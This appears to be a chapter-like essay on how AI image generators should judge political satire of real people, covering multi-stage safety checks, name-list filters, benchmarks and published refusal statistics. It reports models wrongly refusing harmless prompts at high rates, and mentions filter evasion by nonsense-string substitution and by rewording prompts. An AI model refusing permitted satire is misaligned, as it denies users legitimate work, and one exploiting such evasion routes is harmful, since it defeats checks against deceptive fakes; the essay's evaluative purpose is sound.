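A rule on political satire is worth little if people believe it protects one side. OpenAI tells its models to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations", and gives the example of a geometry proof that should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The equivalent for satire is to swap the politicians. If a model declines to make Schumer smile over the shutdown, it should also decline a Democratic group's request to make the Republican leader, John Thune, smile over one of his own quotations.

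The swap has to keep the facts the same. If a court has convicted one senator of taking bribes and nobody has accused the other, a cartoon of the first with a suitcase of cash comments on a known fact, while the same cartoon of the second might suggest a new accusation. A model that treats only the second cartoon with caution isn't biased, as long as it would do the same if the senators' parties were reversed.

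Equal treatment doesn't guarantee equal numbers of refusals. One party's supporters might request realistic fakes more often, and applying a fair rule would then lead to more refusals for them. A developer that adjusted its answers to even out the totals would be treating similar requests differently. But a large gap is a good reason to review individual decisions, and the developer needs to test for bias rather than assume a neutral rule prevents it.

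Treating countries equally is harder, because models know more about some than others. A model that recognises every American senator may mistake a Malawian cabinet minister for a private person and refuse to caricature him. It may also miss a joke that any Malawian would understand, or treat a real event reported in the local papers as an absurd invention. Looking up the name before applying step 5 would prevent many of these mistakes.

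Local law can require different answers. In Thailand, insulting the king can lead to fifteen years in prison, and a company that operates there may decide it has to block caricatures of him. OpenAI's policy for such cases is to tell the user what type of content it has left out and why. That is much better than pretending the model is unable to draw the king. The block should also apply only in the country whose law requires it, whereas Midjourney's ban on pictures of Xi Jinping applied everywhere.

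The rule must treat the developer's own executives and investors like everyone else. In one of OpenAI's examples, its model writes a critique of OpenAI on request, and an image model should just as readily draw the company's chief executive as a robot butler who has locked his employer out of the house.

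## Building the checks and testing them

The picture of the transport minister in her hammock reaches the user only if it gets through several stages of software. A commercial image product typically checks the text of the request, leaves the response to the model, checks any photo the user has uploaded, and checks the finished picture. Each stage processes a different part of the joke. Even if the developer's rule is good, one stage can apply it badly and block the picture, and the developer will find that mistake only by testing for it.

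### One request, four checks

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a sequence much like this. Classifiers, models trained to sort content into categories, refuse some requests before an image is generated. A second safety model, which processes both images and text, then monitors the image generator's inputs and outputs. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a language model for the first check, which should handle jokes better than a classifier that reacts to alarming words.

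Suppose a user uploads a press photo of a defence minister who has overspent on submarines, and asks for a realistic picture of him selling second-hand submarines from a market stall.

| Stage | What it has to go on | What it can judge | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The text | Who is in the picture and what he is doing | How realistic the picture will look |
| Model's own decision | The conversation, the photo and sometimes a web search | Whether the minister really overspent, and so what the joke is about | How the picture will turn out |
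| Input-image check | The uploaded photo | That it shows a real person at a real event | What the user wants done with it, unless the check also reads the prompt |
| Output check | The finished picture | Realism, and whether the joke is visible | Facts outside the frame |

If a user asks for a satirical picture of a minister selling submarines, a crude prompt check might block the request because it involves a politician selling weapons. A model that can search the news has the best chance of interpreting the request correctly. But only the output check can confirm that the joke comes across in the picture. If the generator draws the submarines the size of toys, the picture could pass for a real photo of the minister helping at a charity fair.

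A photo and a prompt can each look harmless alone but be harmful together, such as a news photograph of an arrest and an instruction to add tears. Images 2.5 examines uploaded pictures and prompts in combination to look for malicious edits. A developer would hope this check catches an alteration like the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

Video adds sound. The checks on Sora 2 scanned frames, transcripts of the audio and written descriptions of the scene, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Transcripts are a poor guide to satire. The prime minister's sung and spoken confessions could have the same words, so a check that relied on the transcript would have to block both or allow both.

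Wrongful refusals also add up, because a later stage can't restore a joke that an earlier one has blocked. If four stages each wrongly blocked 2% of acceptable jokes, independently of one another, the product would block almost 8% of them. The prompt check should therefore refuse only requests that no picture could fulfil acceptably, such as one for a sexual image of a real person, and pass doubtful satire to later stages, which have more information.

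### Name lists

The easiest way to recognise a public figure is to check the prompt against a list of names. A developer that honours opt-outs probably needs such a list, but it fails in several ways.

A list of blocked names can miss people when users misspell a name, write it in another alphabet, or use a description such as "the French president" or "the man who founded Amazon". It can also block the wrong requests. A basketball player and a leading machine-learning researcher are both called Michael Jordan, and a list that blocks George Washington may block a picture of traffic on the George Washington Bridge.

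Matching faces instead of names helps when a prompt describes a person without naming them, but it can flag lookalikes. A man who resembles a president might be unable to edit his own holiday photos. Caricature can also prevent a face match, since it changes the proportions that the match depends on.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a keyword list with other filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model. With no filter, 91% of prompts about political figures produced a picture the researchers counted as risky. The list cut this to 18%, while an image filter built to detect nudity made almost no difference. The comparison overstates how well the list works, because the researchers took its names from the same prompts they tested it on. The list also did badly against an attack that replaced listed words with nonsense strings that had the same effect on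 the image model.

### A benchmark that treats satire as a risk

The larger problem with *T2I-RiskyPrompt* is its definition of risk. The paper reviews the usage policies of seven companies and platforms and sorts 6,432 prompts into 14 kinds of risky content. It groups two of these, "political figures" and "political metaphor", as material that "provokes public controversy", and says the metaphors often involve "stigmatized portrayals of political figures".

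That description fits a political cartoon. Thomas Nast drew Boss Tweed as a vulture, and a prompt for that drawing would probably get both labels. A model's score on the benchmark is the share of prompts for which it produces the risky picture, so a model that draws politicians well looks dangerous. Stable Diffusion 3's score of 96.5% on political figures mostly shows that it can draw them.

The benchmark is still useful for its other categories, such as explicit pornography and bloody violence. But a developer who tuned a filter on all 14 categories would train it to block satire, and could then publish the result as a safety improvement.

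### What OpenAI's results show

For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures of every kind, including violence and sexual content. An automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements on each picture to decide whether it broke the rules. OpenAI tested both the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before making the picture. It ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced few forbidden pictures.

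| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the checks | 658 (96.1% of those) | 406 (87.5% of those) |
| Missed by the checks | 27 (0.87% of all pictures) | 58 (0.84% of all pictures) |

Thinking mode produced fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI used safe completion to train it to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. Its checks then caught a smaller share of the forbidden pictures it still produced, perhaps because the obvious cases were already gone. Overall, the two modes would have let through almost the same proportion.

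The two modes may still treat a satirist very differently. Instant mode might draw a borderline joke and then block it, while thinking mode might quietly draw a milder one. OpenAI counts both outcomes as safe, and its figures don't show whether the milder picture kept the point of the joke or whether the model told the user about the change, as it should have with the missing hospital roof.

In instant mode, the image checks alone caught 598 of the 685 forbidden pictures. The prompt check caught 529, but only 60 of those were pictures the image checks had missed. This overlap gives some support to a lighter prompt check for satire. Removing the prompt check completely would be a mistake, since the number of missed pictures would rise from 27 to 87. These figures cover all kinds of forbidden content, and results for satire may differ.

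OpenAI reported its results for Images 2.5 by subject. On political prompts, the version called Sunburst gave a safe picture in 90.4% of cases, blocked 9.2% and showed a forbidden picture in 0.35%. The forbidden share was 0.71% for a second version, Flare, and 1.06% for the older Images 2.0.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of political prompts, so it is hard to tell whether the fall from 1.06% to 0.35% is a real improvement. All the percentages fit a set of 282 prompts, which would mean one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and three for Images 2.0, but a multiple of 282 would fit equally well. If the set had 282 prompts, one failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2%, and three failures with a rate from 0.2% to about 3%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in how often they showed forbidden pictures.

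The row labelled "Other" matters more for satire. It combines religious figures, religious satire, fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, attempts to trick the model, and requests based on images. Sunburst blocked 23.9% of these prompts and showed a forbidden picture for 1.64%. The total doesn't show whether the model blocked fake photos of a senator in bed with a lobbyist or cartoons of a bishop counting money, and OpenAI would have counted a blocked cartoon as a success.

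Comparing results from different system cards would also be unwise. Images 2.0 showed a forbidden picture for 0.87% of prompts in its own card, but for 1.64% when OpenAI retested it alongside Images 2.5, presumably because the prompts, grading or safeguards had changed.

OpenAI's political results seem to conflict with the 80% rate that NewsGuard found for false claims about midterm candidates, but both may be accurate. NewsGuard started from false claims, whereas OpenAI counts pictures that break its own policies. A grader could therefore pass a misleading picture because it breaks no specific rule. For this reason, a developer that reports a failure rate should publish some of the prompts and pictures behind it.

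Neither set of results includes a rate of wrongful refusals. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the new version also makes GIFs, so an output check now has to judge movement. For example, a still of a minister with her eyes closed might just show her blinking, but a GIF of her head sinking onto the desk looks like proof that she fell asleep.

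### Counting wrongful refusals

OpenAI measured wrongful blocks for Sora 2. It collected thousands of adversarial prompts from testers, ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and graded the resulting videos. It then ran the safeguards on the videos and reported, for each subject, the share of unsafe videos stopped and the share of benign videos let through. For political persuasion, these were 95.52% and 98.67%, so the safeguards wrongly blocked about 1.3% of the benign videos.

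This is the right way to report a test, but the low figure shouldn't reassure a satirist much. OpenAI gives both rates "at output", so the rates apparently exclude jokes that the prompt check refused. The test prompts came from people trying to break the rules, and OpenAI has no separate figure for satire. Sora 2 also blocked public figures who hadn't consented, so refusing a joke about a president was correct under that rule.

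The largest public test of wrongful refusals by image models comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*. They built a set of 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

1. They took harmless questions likely to make a chatbot refuse, and had Google's Gemini model rewrite them as requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote new prompts from scratch.
2. Gemini removed any prompts that had become harmful. The researchers checked 100 in each category by hand, and found that at least 92% of the prompts Gemini had passed really were harmless.
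3. They removed near-duplicates.
4. They kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, refused often enough in eight attempts.

They also had Gemini write harmful counterparts for a sample of the prompts. One harmless prompt is for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger, and its counterpart is for a photograph of a crime scene with a similar dagger beside a body.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave a safe response to harmful prompts |
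|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 19.5% |

The researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble, so ordinary users would see different rates. The models are also old. Still, DALL·E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as it did through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. If so, a developer can cut wrongful refusals a lot without training a new model, though the API also responded safely to fewer harmful prompts.

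*OVERT* has no category for public figures; its "privacy (public)" category covers published information about organisations, such as the visiting hours of Buckingham Palace. So we can't use its results to estimate how often image models refuse jokes about politicians. But the method is easy to adapt. Cheng and colleagues changed their instructions to Gemini to fit different copyright policies, and a developer could change them to fit a rule on satire.

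They also tried to reduce refusals by having Gemini reword the harmless prompts. For prompts about illegal activities, rewording cut the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. A developer that rewrites satirical requests could get a similarly low refusal rate by ruining the jokes.

### Can a model recognise satire?

Early models did poorly on tests of visual humor. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2023), Hessel and colleagues gave models cartoons from the *New Yorker* caption contest and asked them to choose the right caption from five. The best model that worked from the pictures scored about 30 percentage points below people. *YesBut* (2024), by Nandy and colleagues, tested models on 2,547 images, 1,084 of them satirical. The models had trouble identifying the satirical ones and explaining what made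 them funny.

Both studies are too old to be a good guide to current models, which are far better at interpreting pictures. Most of the images were also jokes about everyday life, and neither study tested the ability to judge whether a realistic picture of a real politician would fool people.

A model that is very good at recognising satire could still be bad at deciding which images to allow. Suppose a user asks for a realistic photo of a trade minister signing a treaty with a pen from a novelty shop that closed in the scandal that made him famous. A well-informed model would recognise the joke, but most viewers would just see a minister signing a treaty. If the developer tells the model to allow anything it recognises as satire, it will produce convincing fakes whenever the joke is too subtle for most viewers. It makes more sense to test whether the model can predict what viewers will believe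 than whether it can recognise satire.

### Designing a test

A good test uses pairs of requests that differ in only one respect. For example, a finance minister might have cut the budget for school meals. The first request is for a realistic photo of him taking a child's sandwich during a school visit, which could pass for news. The second is for the same photo with a sandwich the size of a bus, so it can't be mistaken for news. A model that follows the sample rule will make the second picture and offer the user an alternative to the first. The tester can then build more pairs by changing how realistic the picture is, how much damage a false belief would do, or whether the person has a public role.

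The model has to get both requests right to pass. Its pattern of mistakes also shows what to fix.

| Ordinary sandwich | Giant sandwich | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not made | Made | The check works |
| Not made | Not made | The check reacts to the minister's name or face |
| Made | Made | The check ignores plausibility |
| Made | Not made | The check reacts to the wrong detail |

Cheng and colleagues found an example of the last pattern. A harmless request for a video game about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while its harmful counterpart, which showed smugglers at work in a warehouse, was allowed.

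Testers can check for political bias by replacing the minister with a counterpart from another party who made a similar cut. They can then do the same with a minister from another country, preferably a small one such as Uruguay. As with the senators and the suitcase of cash, both the facts and the wording have to match.

Suppose a tester runs 500 party swaps and the model treats both politicians the same way in 458 of them. In the other 42, it refuses only the left-wing target 30 times and only the right-wing target 12 times. If party made no difference, those 42 cases should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This is strong evidence of bias, but someone would still need to read the 42 cases to see whether a mismatch in the facts explains the split.

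The requests should come from several sources. Generated prompts are easy to produce, but Cheng and colleagues warn that theirs may follow fixed patterns and be less varied than what people write. A developer could also pay working satirists to write some, because they will think of jokes that a safety team or a language model would not. With users' permission, it could add requests that the product has refused.

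### Who decides the right answer?

Someone has to decide whether the rule allows each request before anyone can count a mistake. At least three people with different politics should label each request without seeing what the model did. For a joke about a Uruguayan minister, at least one of them should know Uruguayan politics. OpenAI apparently used ten judgements by one automated grader, which can even out random errors but not the grader's own bias.

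The developer should also report how often the raters agreed, and a raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two raters each allow 90% of requests and agree on 85%. That sounds good, but if they had allowed 90% each at random they would have agreed 82% of the time anyway. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

(0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so these raters are barely applying the same rule. Such a low score usually means the rule is unclear, and the developer should rewrite it before blaming the model.

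Raters will still disagree on some requests. The developer should keep these requests because they include the cases that satirists and politicians argue about most. It should report them separately and publish a few as worked examples.

Raters can apply the rule, but they can't stand in for viewers, because they have read the prompt and know that every picture is synthetic. A separate group should see the pictures without captions, mixed with real news photographs, including some of strange events. The question should be "Did this happen?" rather than "Did AI make this?", because someone can recognise an AI picture and still think it illustrates a real event. Some viewers should see a cropped version or hear only a video's sound.

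The developer then has to set a limit on how many viewers can take the parody as fact. If 8 viewers out of 100 think the minister stole the sandwich, the true share is probably between 4% and 15%. That might be acceptable for a claim about a sandwich, but not for a claim that the minister stole an election. Any fixed limit will be partly arbitrary, so it is better to choose one before seeing the results.

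This kind of test can itself mislead participants, since it shows them fakes of real politicians. The researchers should tell participants the truth afterwards, but Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that this won't fully undo the effect. Using small panels and fakes with only mild accusations would limit the harm.

### How many requests

A test needs enough requests to measure both kinds of mistake. For a rate, the usual formula is

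n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected rate, m is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If a developer expects to refuse about 5% of allowed requests wrongly and wants to know the rate to within two percentage points, it needs about 456 allowed requests. It needs that many again for each party or country it wants a separate figure for.

Harmful outputs are rarer, so measuring them takes more requests. If a model has no failures on 300 forbidden requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A developer would need about 2,200 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1.06% and 0.35%. That is nearly eight times the 282 prompts that OpenAI seems to have used for political content.

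These numbers assume that the requests are independent. Fifty versions of the stolen sandwich tell the developer much less than fifty different jokes.

### What the error rates mean in use

Checks with a low error rate can still block more allowed requests than forbidden ones. For example, if users make a million requests for pictures of public figures and the rule forbids 1% of them, 10,000 requests are forbidden and 990,000 are allowed. Checks that catch 96% of the forbidden requests and wrongly block 1.33% of the allowed ones, rates borrowed from OpenAI's tests, would block 9,600 forbidden requests and about 13,200 allowed ones.

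| | Forbidden requests | Allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,600 | About 13,200 |
| Shown | 400 | About 976,800 |

About 58% of the blocked requests would be ones that the rule allows. The figures behind this estimate come from two different products, and the result depends heavily on the guess that the rule forbids 1% of requests. If it forbade 10%, only about 11% of the blocks would be mistakes.

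If the developer made the checks stricter, so that they caught 99% of forbidden requests but wrongly blocked 5% of allowed ones, they would stop 300 more harmful pictures and block about 36,300 more acceptable ones, or 121 for each additional harmful picture stopped. That is clearly worthwhile if the harmful pictures are sexual images of real people, but much harder to justify if they are mildly misleading pictures of a minister yawning.

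The adversarial tests in the system cards can't show this trade-off because they contain few ordinary requests. A developer could publish both error rates at several levels of strictness and explain why it chose the level it did, so that outsiders could debate the choice.

### Appeals

A satirist can't fix or contest a refusal without knowing what caused it. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that includes the stage at which a check blocked the picture ("output") and the category ("sexual"). The user had asked for two women in goth makeup hosting a television aerobics show, and complained that ChatGPT always accepted the same request.

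Error messages like this would help people who make satire. A user who learns that the output check rejected a picture for being too believable can make the sandwich bigger, whereas a vague reference to "our policies" doesn't tell them what to change. The same detail also helps people who want to get around the checks, so the developer should say less when a request breaks a fixed limit.

An appeal should go to a slower and more capable model, or to a person, with the prompt, the blocked picture and the user's explanation of the joke. The decision still has to be quick, because jokes about the news go stale. On Sora, OpenAI told users when it had removed their content or penalised them, and gave them a chance to respond. A user whose picture was blocked before it appeared deserves a similar notice and chance to respond.

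### Monitoring after release

Appeals will miss most wrongful refusals, because most people give up or try another product. The developer should also review a random sample of blocked requests every week, with users' names removed. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 blocks would contain about 580 mistakes to learn from.

Random sampling is a poor way to find harmful outputs. Only 400 of about 977,000 pictures shown would be harmful, so a random 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers should instead look at pictures that the checks nearly blocked and at complaints from the people depicted. When a politician complains about a fake, an invisible watermark can help show whether the developer's model made it. If it did, the developer should find the original request and add it to the test, along with a matched request that the rule allows, to make sure the fix doesn't also block the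 acceptable joke.

The developer should run the whole test again after every update to the model or its checks. Some of the requests should stay secret, because a team that sees them all may fix those requests and little else. Outsiders should run their own tests too. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Their tests check for fake election images, so they can't show whether any of the six also became worse at satire.

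The list of people in the test also needs updating. After an election, the test should include new ministers as soon as they take office, because satirists will start mocking them that day and the model may not yet recognize them.
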